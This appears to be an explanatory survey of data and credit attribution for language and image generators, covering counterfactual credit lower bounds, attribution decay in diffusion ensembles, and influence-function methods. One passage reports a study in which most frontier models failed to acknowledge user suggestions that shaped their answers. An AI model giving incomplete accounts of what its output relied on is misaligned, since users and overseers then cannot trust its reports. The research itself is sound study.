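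In general, the number of queries grows at least as fast as 2^ℓ/(ℓ log ℓ) for a string of length ℓ. This bound also applies to wrappers that only approximate the optimal probability of giving credit, as long as their error never exceeds some constant less than 1/2. A wrapper could stay within 1/2 of the optimum by ignoring the model and tossing a coin to decide on credit.

### How far the lower bound reaches

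A wrapper needs few queries to find out whether the document affected a text that the model has already written. For a 21-bit text, it can ask for the probability of each bit with the document and again without it, which takes 42 queries, and multiply each set of probabilities. This is a removal test for a single output, and the hidden string does not prevent it. CCA requires exponentially many queries because it makes the credit on one text depend on every other text the model might have written.

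The theorem is also a worst-case result about models Cohen and Zhang built to be difficult. An engineer who could read z in the model's code would know at once when to give credit, and Cohen and Zhang note that their formula solves the problem efficiently for these models. They leave open whether access to a model's internals helps in general.

Some real designs avoid the problem by crediting more documents than they need to. Suppose a system searches its store once, using only the prompt, and scores each document independently of the others. If it always credits everything it retrieves, it satisfies CCA exactly, because deleting a document it didn't retrieve changes nothing, and the ones it did retrieve are exempt because they are credited. The drawback is a longer credit set, which will include documents the model retrieved but didn't use. If the system searches again as the text grows,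 the Lisbon problem returns.

The restriction to δ = 0 matters. Suppose δ is one in a million, with ε and γ as before. The wrapper then doesn't have to credit the document until the prompt contains all but the last 17 bits of the hidden string, because until then the document's effect is smaller than δ. With a 100-bit string, a searcher would have to guess 83 bits before getting any clue, so this argument no longer gives an exponential bound, though a different one might. Cohen and Zhang list positive δ among their open questions, along with later, looser versions of differential privacy.

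They are more pessimistic about letting the wrapper alter the text slightly. They conjecture that a similar lower bound holds if the permitted change shrinks fast enough as the text gets longer.

### Doubts about the definition

Cohen and Zhang show that CCA can require frequent credit for a document that has almost no effect, and they question whether it is the right definition of credit. They suggest that using a positive δ, or allowing small changes to the text, might solve this problem.

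A positive δ removes this problem for the hidden string with an empty prompt, because it lets the system ignore effects on very rare texts, but it doesn't help when a document suppresses a common text. Suppose a user asks a company's chatbot how the last quarter went. The chatbot gives an incorrect sales figure in 5 per cent of its answers without a certain internal memo, but in only 0.01 per cent with it. The ratio p(y)/q(y) is then 0.002, so with ε = 0 the system must credit the memo in at least 99.8 per cent of runs, including those where the answer is only about hiring. A δ of one in a million barely changes this number.

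Formally, each output still has its own credit set, but the memo would be in the set for almost every answer to that prompt, so a reader would learn much more about the prompt than about the answer. Livni and colleagues introduced the definition for learning algorithms, where there is usually a single result to credit. A chatbot gives many different answers to the same question, and a condition on their whole distribution is a poor guide to which of them used the memo.

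It is also unclear what "as little credit as possible" should mean when there is more than one document. A system might minimise the number of documents it credits, the probability of crediting a particular one, or the user's licence fees. Cohen and Zhang doubt that any one way of giving credit is best for every dataset and every such measure. Developers might have to choose among systems that each do better for some documents and worse for others. Cohen and Zhang also ask for a simple condition under which token-by-token credit works for the whole text. When the credit for each token is exact, one condition is that the product of the no-credit chances must be the same for every text that the model could write without the document. This is a severe restriction, because a text's content then can't affect how likely the system is to credit the document.

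Work from later in 2026 addresses related problems rather than these questions. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove a positive result about graded scores. They take a response a model has already produced and estimate how its log-probability, or some other measurement, would change if any one token of the prompt were removed. Doing this directly takes one evaluation of the model per token. Their algorithm needs a number of evaluations that depends on the permitted error but not on the prompt's length. It treats deletion as gradual, from 0 (the token is present) to 1 (it is gone), and calculates exactly how the measurement changes with a small first step towards deleting each token. It estimates the remaining, nonlinear part of the change from random combinations of tokens, and deletes a few tokens outright where its estimates are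 least certain.

This requires the model's derivatives, so it wouldn't work for a wrapper with only black-box access. The guarantee also assumes the joint effects of deleting many tokens shrink quickly at higher orders. Liaw and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. Their scores describe one response and put no condition on the other responses the model might have given.

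Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, measure how often models give credit correctly, without proving any guarantees. They asked factual questions together with a user's suggested answer and told each model to state what its answer relied on. They also asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion, but at most once in the four runs without it. Nine of eleven frontier models acknowledged influential suggestions in only 1 to 31 per cent of cases. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71 per cent of them, but it also credited 65 per cent of the suggestions that had made no difference.

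The researchers then fine-tuned four open models on their own answers, changing only the closing statement of credit to match the result of the removal test. A model that gave credit at random would score 0.5 on their measure, which weights missing and surplus credit equally. The four models scored between 0.49 and 0.80 before this training and between 0.85 and 0.90 after it. One still got about one response in six wrong. Training on users' suggestions alone made credit for other kinds of information, such as retrieved passages, less accurate. The removal test is also narrower than CCA, because it counts a suggestion as influential only if the model adopts the suggested answer. A source that changed the wording, or pushed the model towards some other answer, would count as having no influence.

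## Experiments that remove data exactly and generate again

Removing a painting from an image generator's training data means retraining the model, which takes far more computation than removing a suggestion from a prompt and running the model again. A thorough test repeats the training for every painting. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, avoid most of this retraining for diffusion models. They found that the more data a model is trained on, the less its pictures change when any single image, person or artist is missing from that data. They call this *attribution decay*.

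### Taking an item out without retraining

A diffusion model starts from random noise, which researchers can save and reuse. To test how a painting in the training data affected a picture, they can train a second model without that painting, give it the same noise and prompt, and compare the two pictures.

Training a new model without each of 744 artists in turn would require 744 extra models. An earlier version of the work, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), reports that one model took a few days to train on 50,000 artworks by 2,108 artists. At two days per model, leaving out each of those 2,108 artists in turn would take more than eleven years if the models were trained one at a time.

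Researchers built a *diffusion ensemble*, which consists of separate diffusion models called components. Each component is trained on a different selection of the data. At every step from noise to picture, the program averages the predictions of all the components. To remove a painting, the researchers switch off (*ablate*) every component that was trained on it and average the predictions of the rest.

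If two paintings always went to the same components, removing one would also remove the other. Dai and Gifford therefore give each item its own combination of components, with the same number for every item. With four components and two per item, there are six possible combinations, enough to separate six items.

| Item | Components that learn from it | Components left after removing P |
|---|---|---|
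| P | 1, 2 | none |
| Q | 1, 3 | 3 |
| R | 1, 4 | 4 |
| S | 2, 3 | 3 |
| T | 2, 4 | 4 |
| U | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |

Removing P switches off components 1 and 2, but every other item still has at least one active component trained on it. The same holds for any number of components. If removing P also removed Q, every component trained on Q would also have been trained on P. Since each item is assigned to the same number of components, P and Q would then have the same combination, which the rule forbids.

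Twelve components, with six assigned to each item, allow 924 combinations, which is enough for all 744 artists. Each further component roughly doubles the number. Dai and Gifford used 22 or 24 components in the ensembles of the 2024 version. They still had to generate a new picture for every removal, so testing one picture from a model with 50,000 training images took up to a few days.

Averaging several models could have ruined the pictures, so they also trained 24 ordinary diffusion models on the same data. The ensembles' scores on a standard measure of image quality rarely differed from the ordinary models' by much more than a factor of two. The ensembles compared more favorably when there was more data. With little data, they produced noticeably blurry portraits in one case.

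The method can't remove data from a generator already trained in the usual way, because every parameter was trained on the whole collection.

### The counterfactual radius

For each generated picture, Dai and Gifford remove every unit of training data in turn and measure how far the picture moves. The *counterfactual radius* is the largest of these distances. Write G(D, r) for the picture that a model trained on dataset D makes from noise r, and d for the distance between two pictures. Then

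radius = the maximum, over all units s in D, of d(G(D, r), G(D − s, r)).

If a model has three training works and removing each one separately changes a picture by 9, 2 and 1, the radius is the largest change, 9. A small radius means that no single unit made much difference.

These experiments measure the distance between images mainly in two ways. Pixel distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding pixels. It can mislead, because moving a face slightly to the left changes many pixels but hardly changes the content. Semantic distance uses OpenCLIP, a model that converts each image into a list of numbers reflecting what it depicts, and compares the two lists.

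This comparison fixes the noise, whereas counterfactual credit attribution (CCA) compares probabilities. Suppose removing a work changes the picture for only one noise sample in 100. Then no outcome's probability can change by more than 0.01, so the two distributions are close with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01. But a model trained without the work might make exactly the same pictures equally often from different noise, and then the radii would be large although no probability had changed. Small radii across many noise samples are therefore better evidence that a work didn't matter than large radii are that it did.

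Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images each. The images came from seven public collections, including handwritten digits, clothing, celebrity photographs and paintings. Each removal took out a single image in 16 ensembles, every image of one person in six, and every work by one artist in two. They averaged the radii of 25 to 100 pictures from each ensemble.

### How the radius falls as data grows

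The average radius follows an inverse power law, so each tenfold increase in training images divides the expected radius by the same factor. On logarithmic scales, training set size accounts for 85 per cent of the variation (R²) between ensembles in pixel distance and 59 per cent in semantic distance. Much of the variation in semantic distance therefore has another source, perhaps the kind of image. With DINOv2, another semantic measure, the trend was not statistically significant in the 2024 version (p = 0.06), but Dai and Gifford report significant decay in 2026.

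The radius falls as the collection of single images grows, even though the radius is a maximum and a larger collection allows more removals that could produce a big change. This supports the finding.

One possible explanation is that a single image makes up a smaller share of a larger collection. To test this, Dai and Gifford randomly divided a set of digits into 96 units, so that each removal took away about 1 per cent of the data, which is about three images out of 256 or 85 out of 8,192. The radius still fell as the collection grew, so removing 85 images from the large set changed a generated picture less than removing three from the small one. It also fell when they showed each image to the models the same number of times regardless of the collection's size, and when the models worked from text prompts or class labels.

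A more serious worry is that ablation removes more than the item. In the table, removing P also halves the number of components trained on Q, R, S and T, while U keeps both of its components. Some of the change in a picture therefore comes from losing half the ensemble. Components trained on more data probably agree more, so losing half of them would matter less. A small radius is still informative, because it means a generator that wasn't trained on the item made nearly the same picture. But the power law doesn't measure how quickly one item's own influence declines.

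Retraining avoids this problem. Dai and Gifford trained one ordinary model on 256 digits and 256 more with one digit left out of each one's training data, then did the same with 1,024 digits, for a total of 1,282 models. The radius was again significantly smaller for the larger set on both distances. They found the same result with small pictures of clothing. This confirms the direction of the effect without ablation, though only for simple images and a fourfold increase in data.

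There is less evidence about artists. One of the two ensembles was trained on 1,336 portraits by 744 artists, fewer than two each on average. The other was trained on the 50,000 works by 2,108 artists, or about 24 each. The radius was significantly smaller for the second ensemble, but the two collections also differ in subject matter. Neither ensemble tests an artist who supplied a large share of the data.

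Removal may also be incomplete in these two ensembles. According to the 2024 version, their components work on images compressed by Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which also turns the results back into pictures. The autoencoder was trained on a vast collection that may include some of the same artworks, and switching off components does not remove their influence on the autoencoder. For the celebrity photographs, Dai and Gifford trained a separate autoencoder on images that the ensembles did not use, but they did not do this for the artworks.

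### Resemblance becomes a poor guide

Dai and Gifford test an obvious way to trace a picture, which is to find the most similar training image. They remove that image, or everything by the matched person or artist, generate again, and compare the new picture with the full collection. If its closest match is still in the removed data, the resemblance did not depend on that data, and they count the original match as false.

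Matches can also change for incidental reasons, such as the loss of components. To correct for this, a control experiment removes a random unit other than the matched one and measures how often the match survives. The *false attribution rate* is the survival rate after removing the matched unit, divided by the survival rate after removing a random one. If 54 of 100 matches survive removal of the matched unit and 90 of 100 survive removal of a random one, the rate is 0.54/0.90 = 0.60.

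Across the 24 ensembles, the rate tended to be higher with more training data. The pattern was clearest in two longer series of ensembles, one trained on digits and one on clothing, where the rate rose with almost every increase in data. Two examples show the difference for art. For a picture from the model with 1,336 artworks, the closest match was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing everything by Campin changed the picture significantly. For a picture from the model with 50,000 artworks, the closest match was a landscape by Thomas Jones, and removing everything by Jones left the picture largely unchanged.

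The 2024 version ranks all the removals by how much each one changes a generated picture. In small collections, removing the image most similar to that picture tended to rank high, but its rank became closer to random as collections grew.

Resemblance can also make a method of estimating influence look better than it is. In a test with 384 training images, Dai and Gifford took 1,024 generated pictures and listed, for each, the eight training images most similar to it and the eight whose removal changed it most. The two lists shared at least one image for 272 pictures when they used ablation and 283 when they retrained, compared with about 159 expected by chance. With a faster approximation, which turns components down slightly and extrapolates to switching them off, the lists overlapped for 838. A person judging by eye would probably prefer the approximation, but according to both methods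 that actually remove images, most of those look-alikes were not among the eight most influential.

### How small a radius counts as none

Whether generated pictures are "often" unattributable, as the paper's title claims, depends on how small the radius must be for a picture to count. Dai and Gifford found pictures with a radius of exactly zero only when they restricted every pixel to black or white. Of 3,731 digits they generated this way, 14 (0.4 per cent) stayed identical under every removal.

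Each removal in this test took out more images than in the others but switched off a smaller share of the components. According to the 2024 version, the researchers grouped 59,984 images at random into 190 units, so each removal took out about 316 images. Each component was trained on only about a tenth of the data, so a removal switched off two of the 20 components rather than half.

Requiring a zero radius would be too strict for ordinary pictures, because tiny uncontrolled variations almost always change some pixel value. Dai and Gifford propose calling a picture nearly unattributable if its radius is below a threshold that depends on the purpose. If no removal visibly changes the picture, a viewer has little reason to credit any single item.

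### From 162,770 images to a billion

Some commercial generators were trained on about a billion images, roughly 6,000 times as many as the largest ensemble was. In the 2024 version, Dai and Gifford extend their fitted line to 100 million images and predict a radius that viewers could not perceive.

That prediction assumes that a larger collection only adds more images of the same subjects. The ensemble with 162,770 images was trained only on celebrity photographs, so nearly every picture resembled thousands of others. A billion images from the web also cover many more subjects, some of them rare. If a prompt names an illustrator with only a handful of drawings online, the model may depend heavily on those drawings, however many images of other subjects it was trained on. Dai and Gifford's text-prompted ensembles don't test this case, because they too generate celebrity faces.

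Memorised images are another exception. Dai and Gifford point out that even commercial models sometimes produce near-identical copies of training images, at a rate of around one in a million in earlier research. If the copied image appears only once in the data, removing it should change the output, and the radius will be large.

If the image appears many times, removing one file may change nothing. The radius would then label an almost perfect copy unattributable, because it compares only pictures. CCA also compares credit sets, which protects it against duplicates.

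Dai and Gifford found that a generated digit can look exactly like a training image and still remain the same after that image is removed, where a set of thousands contains many nearly identical sevens. They did not show this for a recognisable copy of a particular painting. Press coverage has sometimes gone further than the experiments. For example, Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* says that a picture can look exactly like an artist's work and still remain the same after that work is removed.

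Paul Melcher, who has worked in image licensing for more than twenty years, argues in Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources* that a model cannot reproduce a specific painting it has no information about. Any large collection also contains other reproductions, crops and descriptions of the painting, so the model can still learn it after one file is removed.

### When many works would each have been enough

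Melcher's point is a case of *overdetermination*, in which several causes are present and the result would have happened without any one of them. Suppose a model has learned from 30 similar seascapes and will produce a certain stormy sea as long as at least ten of them are in its training data. As with the two copies of A, removing any one seascape doesn't change the picture, but if all 30 are removed, the model no longer produces it. The seascapes are jointly responsible for the picture even though none was necessary. The Shapley value would give each one thirtieth of the credit.

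Dai's argument for unattributability in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) is that if the output stays the same whichever single item is removed, it makes little sense to attribute it to any one piece of data. That is reasonable if "attribute" means finding one item that the picture could not have been generated without. But the data as a whole may still have mattered, and individual items may still have contributed.

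The false attribution rate has the same weakness. If a generated sea most resembles one of the 30 seascapes, it will probably still do so when generated again without that seascape in the training data. Dai and Gifford's test would then count the match as false, even though the original model learned to generate that sea partly from that seascape.

Yavuz (2026), in *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, asked whether a model could still imitate David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* after all of Hockney's work was removed from its training data. Dai called such scenarios speculative but said that it could if traces of the painting remained in the data. Yavuz gives parodies and glimpses of the painting in other images as possible traces. If the model learns what the painting looks like from a parody, though, that information still came from Hockney's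 painting. Removing an artist's own files therefore tests whether the model needed those files, but it can't rule out that the model relied on the artist's work indirectly.

Dai and Gifford answer the general objection by saying that they study single units. They list the absence of combined removals as a limitation in the 2024 version, and they say in the 2026 paper that their results do not rule out attribution to larger sets. They also use the difference between single units and larger sets to explain why other researchers keep reporting successful attribution methods. Those researchers usually test a method by removing a large block of data that it identifies as influential, and a large block can matter even when no single member does. Dai and Gifford conclude that refining such methods is unlikely to make attribution work for individual images, people or artists.

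In their own 2024 experiments, they trained ensembles on ten classes of digits or clothing and removed one whole class at a time. The removed class generally became rarer among the generated pictures, by similar amounts whether they used ablation or retraining. So the images of a digit collectively affect how often the model generates it, even where removing one of them has little effect.

*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) reports a similar experiment with art. The researchers started with equal numbers of Japanese ukiyo-e prints and post-impressionist paintings, deleted one style and retrained the model. For comparison, they deleted the same number of images at random from both styles. Deleting a style produced a clear style-specific change in how accurately the model removed noise from pictures it had not seen. They did not measure the pictures the model generates, so the result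 shows that a style affects the model but does not show which outputs depend on that style.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, is more pessimistic about attribution in the same MIT article. Reliable attribution would show whether a model's output resembles a protected work because of copying or coincidence, but Grimmelmann thinks the study gives reason to expect attribution to fail for the models people care about. Attribution to a single item may well fail. But if a picture stays the same after one item is removed, that isn't evidence of coincidence, because it would also stay the same if the model could copy another version of the work.

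It is hard to choose a group that is large enough to matter but small enough to be worth naming. Dai and Gifford note that crediting the entire training set would always be correct but trivial. They expect any useful grouping to be coarser than a person or an artist. Methods for scoring groups aim for a level between the individual and the whole training set.

### Redundancy as an explanation

Dai and Gifford conjecture that the features a model relies on are spread redundantly across its training data, so a model missing one image can learn the same features from others, except where the data is sparse. They did not test this directly, but experiments with models that share no training images support it.

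Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues, in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), trained models on separate sets of 100,000 celebrity photographs. Starting from the same noise, the models generated nearly identical faces, which makes it unsurprising that removing one photograph has little effect. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) describes the same dependence on training-set size that Dai and Gifford found. Two models trained on separate sets of 1,000 images or fewer soon diverged when cleaning up slightly noisy images, while with 10,000 or more the divergence was about ten times smaller.

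The shared noise strongly affects these comparisons. A diffusion program typically starts from noise and adds fresh noise at each step. In *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) generated faces with the models of Kadkhodaie and colleagues and varied the two kinds of noise separately. The average similarity between pictures was 0.91 when the added noise was the same and 0.02 when it was not, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. They saw the same pattern in models trained on only 500 butterfly pictures each. So the noise largely determines which of its possible pictures a model makes, and part of the stability that Dai and Gifford measure comes from reusing it. This reuse can't explain attribution decay, though, because Dai and Gifford reuse the noise at every training-set size.

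Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan suggest in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) that the models have similar averages and correlations in common. They split photographs of faces into two non-overlapping sets of 30,000 and fitted both a simple linear noise remover and full neural networks to each set. Given the same noise, even the two linear noise removers made visibly similar faces. A linear noise remover can use only averages and correlations across the whole collection, and one image has very little effect on those. For example, removing one of 100,000 images changes the average brightness of a pixel by at most one hundred-thousandth of its range.

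The same reasoning explains why removing a random 1 per cent of the data matters less as the collection grows, since a large random sample has nearly the same averages as the rest of the data. Items in a single style have different averages, so removing all of them can shift the overall averages however large the collection is.

If redundancy causes attribution decay, removing duplicates from the training data should make outputs easier to attribute, as Dai and Gifford suggest. The experiment by Kadkhodaie and colleagues implies a limit to how much this can help. Before training, they removed images that were more than 95 per cent similar to an image in the other set, and the models still converged on the same faces. Even without copies of a photograph, a model can learn how faces look from thousands of others.

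Dai and Gifford also expect attribution decay in other kinds of model, because the redundancy is in the data. They have not tested language models, but *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an experiment in which every exact occurrence of 1,000 memorised passages was removed from a language model's training data and a new model was trained. A significant fraction of the passages could still be extracted word for word from the new model.

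In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages that a model could finish exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and retrained the model from scratch. The new model could still finish about 40 per cent of them, in many cases because the data still contained near-copies or shorter fragments. When they also deleted text that partly matched a passage, the figure fell to about 1 per cent.

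## Estimates of influence and how well they match retraining

Retraining a large model without each item in turn is too expensive, so researchers usually estimate the result instead. An *influence score* estimates how much one training item changed a given output. Researchers calculate it from the finished model or from copies saved during training.

### The influence formula

Most influence scores come from a formula that predicts how a model's *loss* on an output would change if a training item were missing. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text or picture. For text, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that text. In the three-work example, removing A cuts the probability of output 1 from 0.30 to 0.02, which raises the loss on that output by 2.71.

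Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, write the score of a training document d for an output q as

score(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(d).

The rightmost term, ∇L(d), is the gradient of the loss on d, a list with one number per parameter giving how fast that loss rises as the parameter increases. Training on d pushed the parameters in the opposite direction, so without d they would have settled a little further along this gradient. How much further depends on the Hessian, H, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves. In directions where it curves sharply, the other documents keep the parameters from moving much, but where it is nearly flat, removing one document can move them a long way. Multiplying ∇L(d) by the inverse, H⁻¹, estimates how the parameters would shift without d. Multiplying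 that shift by ∇L(q) converts it into a change in the loss on the output. A positive score means that the model would give the output a lower probability without d.

In a model with a single parameter, the estimate can come very close to the result of retraining. Suppose a model always guesses the same number, and its loss is half the squared error. If its 100 training numbers average 5, training sets the guess to 5. For the training number 9 and the output 8, the gradients are 5 − 9 = −4 and 5 − 8 = −3. The score is their product divided by H, which is 1 here, so the 9 scores 12. Each item has a weight of one hundredth in the average loss, so the formula predicts that removing the 9 will raise the loss on 8 by 0.12. Retraining without the 9, which here means recomputing the average, raises it by 0.122. A training number of 1 would score −12, because it pulls the guess away from 8.

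The derivation assumes that training has minimized the loss and that removing one item changes the model only slightly. The first assumption often fails for large neural networks. The second is least reliable for the items that most affect an output, such as A.

The Hessian is the main practical obstacle, because it has a row and a column for every parameter. Yu and colleagues trained only 130 million parameters of their language model, and the Hessian for those alone would have about 17 quadrillion entries.

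### Cheaper versions

The crudest shortcut, Grad-Dot, leaves out H and takes the dot product of the two gradients. TRAK compresses each gradient with a random matrix, for example from 130 million numbers to 4,000. This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, and a curvature table for 4,000 numbers has only 16 million entries.

EK-FAC keeps the full gradients and simplifies H. It ignores interactions between layers, and it approximates the curvature within each layer with two tables, one describing the signals that enter the layer and one describing the gradients at its output. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two tables have a million entries each, whereas the full table would have a trillion.

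TracIn instead uses copies of the model that developers save during training. It adds up the gradient products from all of these copies, giving more weight to periods when training changed the parameters faster. It can therefore detect the influence of a document that mattered early in training, even if the finished model has nothing left to learn from it.

All these methods need a gradient for every training item. The software in *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) runs several of them on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four graphics processors, but each timing run covered only 512 short passages.

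For image generators, some researchers make the model forget the generated picture, rather than training images, and then check which training images it has become worse at. One round of forgetting therefore gives scores for the whole training set. *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called MUCS. A copy of the model continues its ordinary training while extra updates raise its loss on the generated picture, until it does about as badly on that picture as a network with random parameters. MUCS then compares the loss on each training image before and after this process, dividing the difference by the sum of the two losses. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 0.33, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 scores only 0.09.

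The program has to add the same noise to an image in both measurements, or random fluctuations hide the effect. Using different noise reduced accuracy by 19 per cent on one image collection. Serrà and colleagues acknowledge that forgetting in this direction does not establish that a training image caused the output. It is still useful because earlier experiments found that its effect correlates with that of forgetting the training image itself.

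### Checking the scores

The most direct way to check an influence estimate is to remove the item, retrain the model and see whether the output changes as predicted. But training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Han, Liu and colleagues point out in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026) that the measured effect of a single item can therefore vary from one retraining to the next.

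Many researchers retrain on random subsets of the data instead. They predict each new model's behaviour on the output by adding up the scores of the items in its subset, then measure how well the predictions match the actual behaviour. This check, the *linear datamodeling score*, doesn't require any single item to have a visible effect, but it assumes that effects add up. Suppose the data contains two copies of A, and the probability of output 1 is 0.30 after training on either copy or both, and 0.02 after training on neither. No two scores for the copies can add up to give all of these probabilities.

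Serrà and colleagues advise against the linear datamodeling score and instead remove the top-scoring items together. They generated 20 pictures, removed the top 2 per cent of training images for each one, retrained once and generated the pictures again from the same noise. They did this six times. Their measure is the chance that a picture changes more after this removal than after a random one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. MUCS scored 0.76 to 0.90 on three image collections, and the best gradient-based method scored 0.72 to 0.79.

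Researchers can also test influence estimates with planted facts, which takes less compute because it requires no retraining. They train a model on documents containing invented facts, so they know which documents taught the model each fact, and check whether those documents get the highest scores. However, this test identifies the documents that state a fact, and the model may not have needed any particular one of them to learn it.

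### Fifty documents that teach one fact

Yu and colleagues used planted facts to vary one property of the training data at a time. In one task, they taught a language model with four billion parameters about 50 invented functions, each of which always returns the same invented symbol. Another language model wrote the training documents, which were about 140 words each and ranged in style from tutorials to cheat sheets. The test questions, such as "The output of f7(67) is", use wording that appears in none of the documents.

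Each method then ranked all the training documents by their influence on the answer. If N documents teach a fact, *recall* is the share of them that appear in the top N. A random ranking would have a recall of 2 per cent, whatever N is.

With one document per fact, TRAK's recall was about 0.9 and EK-FAC's was 0.70. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK's recall fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC's fell to 0.45. Every other gradient-based method stayed below 0.35 throughout. On a second task, which used invented rules for sorting everyday objects into two queues, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32. Adding more facts had less effect than adding more documents about each fact.

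BM25, a standard search formula that only matches words, did well on both tasks. The tasks were easy for it because each function has a unique name that appears in both the question and the right documents. But the gradient-based methods failed to detect this connection, even though it was plainly visible in the text.

When Yu and colleagues also added decoy documents that copy the wording of the question but describe other functions, TRAK's recall fell almost to zero. They treat the decoys as irrelevant, but each one ends in the same answer symbol as the real fact, so it could have taught the model to produce that symbol after that wording. A high score for a decoy may therefore be correct, and only retraining without that decoy would show whether it is.

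They traced the low recall to the usual loss. At each token, its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. This factor halves the gradient when the model was 50 per cent sure of the token, and makes it a hundred times smaller at 99 per cent. A model that has learned a fact well is nearly certain of the token that states it, while irrelevant words that are harder to predict keep large gradients. These words then outweigh the important token when the gradient is averaged over the whole document. More documents about a fact probably make the model surer of it, which would explain why repetition hurts.

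Yu and colleagues remedy this with two changes. They replace the usual loss, −log p, with −log(p/(1 − p)), whose gradient lacks the shrinking factor, and they average only a document's highest-scoring tokens, typically ten. In one difficult case, using Grad-Dot with decoys and 50 documents per fact, recall was 0.01 with neither change, 0.30 with only the top tokens, 0.35 with only the new loss and 1.00 with both. Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

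Yu and colleagues also ran a removal experiment on an existing collection of facts, because high recall doesn't show that the model needed these documents. They deleted the top-ranked documents, retrained and measured how much accuracy fell. At the largest deletion, using the corrected scores increased the fall from 8 to 40 per cent for TRAK and from 30 to 46 per cent for EK-FAC. This is good evidence for the new loss. Keeping only the top tokens made little difference here, and in practice developers have no known answers they can use to choose how many tokens to keep.

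The benchmark covers only single-token answers, so it does not show how well the corrected scores work for a poem or an essay.

### Scores that belong to the model

A training item can score highly for an output because it influences everything the model produces. Han and colleagues note that several earlier studies found the same few training items at the top of the list for almost every output. A payment scheme based on such scores would pay the same musicians whatever anyone generated. It would appear to credit items for their influence on a particular output, but much of each score would reflect their influence on the model as a whole.

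Han and colleagues measured this in four music generators, which they had trained further on 30,000 ten-second segments from 10,000 tracks. Each model generated 480 pieces, and the researchers scored every segment for every piece with six methods and three variants of TRAK. They split each score into three parts. The *global* part is the segment's average score over all the pieces. The *group* part is how much higher or lower than this the segment's average is for pieces with similar patterns of scores, and the *specific* part is the remainder.

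Suppose a segment scores 5, 3, 1 and −1 for four pieces, and the first two form a group. The global part is the overall average, 2. That group averages 4, which is 2 above the overall average, so its group part is 2. The first piece scores 1 above its group's average, so only 1 of its 5 points is specific to it.

The split between global and specific variation depends heavily on the method. For the larger InspireMusic model, 65 per cent of the variation in TracIn's scores was global and 18 per cent was specific. For the same model and pieces, 4 per cent of the variation in TRAK's scores was global and 92 per cent was specific. A large specific share doesn't show that a method is accurate, because the variation in random scores would be about 0.2 per cent global and about 98 per cent specific.

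Han and colleagues' results don't support earlier researchers' view that global influence comes from items with unusually large gradients. Comparing gradients by direction and not size left the global share almost unchanged, at 40 per cent for the larger InspireMusic model either way. The gradients of different outputs point partly in the same direction, and segments whose gradients also point that way tend to score highly for all of them.

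Global influence is also a real effect, not just a flaw in the scores. The researchers retrained the models without the 3,000 segments that had the highest global scores, and compared the results with retraining without 3,000 random segments. In the smaller MusicGen model, deleting the segments that TRAK ranked highest lowered the average probability of each token in the 480 pieces by about 0.3 per cent. Deleting the segments with the highest specific scores for one prompt lowered it by about 0.7 per cent more for that prompt's pieces than for others in the same group. All such comparisons across the four models went in the expected direction.

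Subtracting the global part therefore changes what the score measures. A segment that matters to every piece also matters to this one, and a removal test on this piece would include that effect. The specific score measures whether this piece depends on the segment more than other pieces do. It may be a better basis for dividing a payment, but a low score is weak evidence that the segment wasn't used.

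The specific part also has two limits as a measure of influence on a single output. First, the deletion test averaged scores over five pieces generated from the same prompt, so it confirms influence on the prompt's outputs as a group, not on any one of them. Second, the specific part depends on how the researchers group the pieces. Grouping by genre instead of by score patterns changed about half of the top 50 segments for a piece with the simplest methods, and 20 to 36 per cent with the others. The groups based on scores matched neither genre nor simple features of the sound, and no test has shown which grouping is right.

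Serrà and colleagues looked for the same problem in image generators by comparing the top 2 per cent of training images for different outputs. Two random lists of that size share 2 per cent of their images. For most methods, the lists shared between 2 and 7 per cent, and for MUCS between 3 and 4 per cent. The overlap was highest, at 26 to 40 per cent, for AbU (attribution by unlearning), an earlier method that also makes the model forget the output.

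Low overlap between the lists for different outputs shows that a method does not return nearly the same list every time, but random lists have low overlap too. The case for MUCS is stronger because removing the images on its lists also changed the generated pictures much more than removing random images did. Removing the images on AbU's lists had little more effect than random removal. The test may be somewhat unfair to AbU, though, because overlapping lists contain fewer distinct images, so removing them changes the training data less.

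### Crediting a group by unlearning it

Because of attribution decay, single items may matter too little to credit, but a whole style or an artist's catalogue might matter enough. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, estimate what would happen if an entire group were missing from the training data. For each group, they copy the trained model and make the copy forget the group, while a second objective keeps it close to the original on all the other data. A group's score is how much the generated picture's log-probability drops from the original model to the copy. They estimate this using a lower bound on the log-probability, because the exact value takes a lot of computation for diffusion models.

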